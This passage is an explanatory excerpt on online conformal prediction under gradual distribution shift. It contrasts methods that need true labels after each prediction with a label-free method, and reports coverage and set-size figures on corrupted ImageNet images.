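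These methods also need the true label after every prediction. This may be acceptable if a pathologist reads every slide anyway, but when the label is five-year survival, the correction comes years too late. Kasa and colleagues compared online methods with their own label-free method on ImageNet photographs with gradually changing corruption. A fixed threshold had 59% coverage. An online method by Gibbs and Candès reached the 90% target with sets averaging 101 of the 1,000 labels, while the label-free method reached 88% with sets averaging 22. Over the worst stretch of 128 images, however, coverage differed from the target by 20 percentage points without true labels and by 7 with them.
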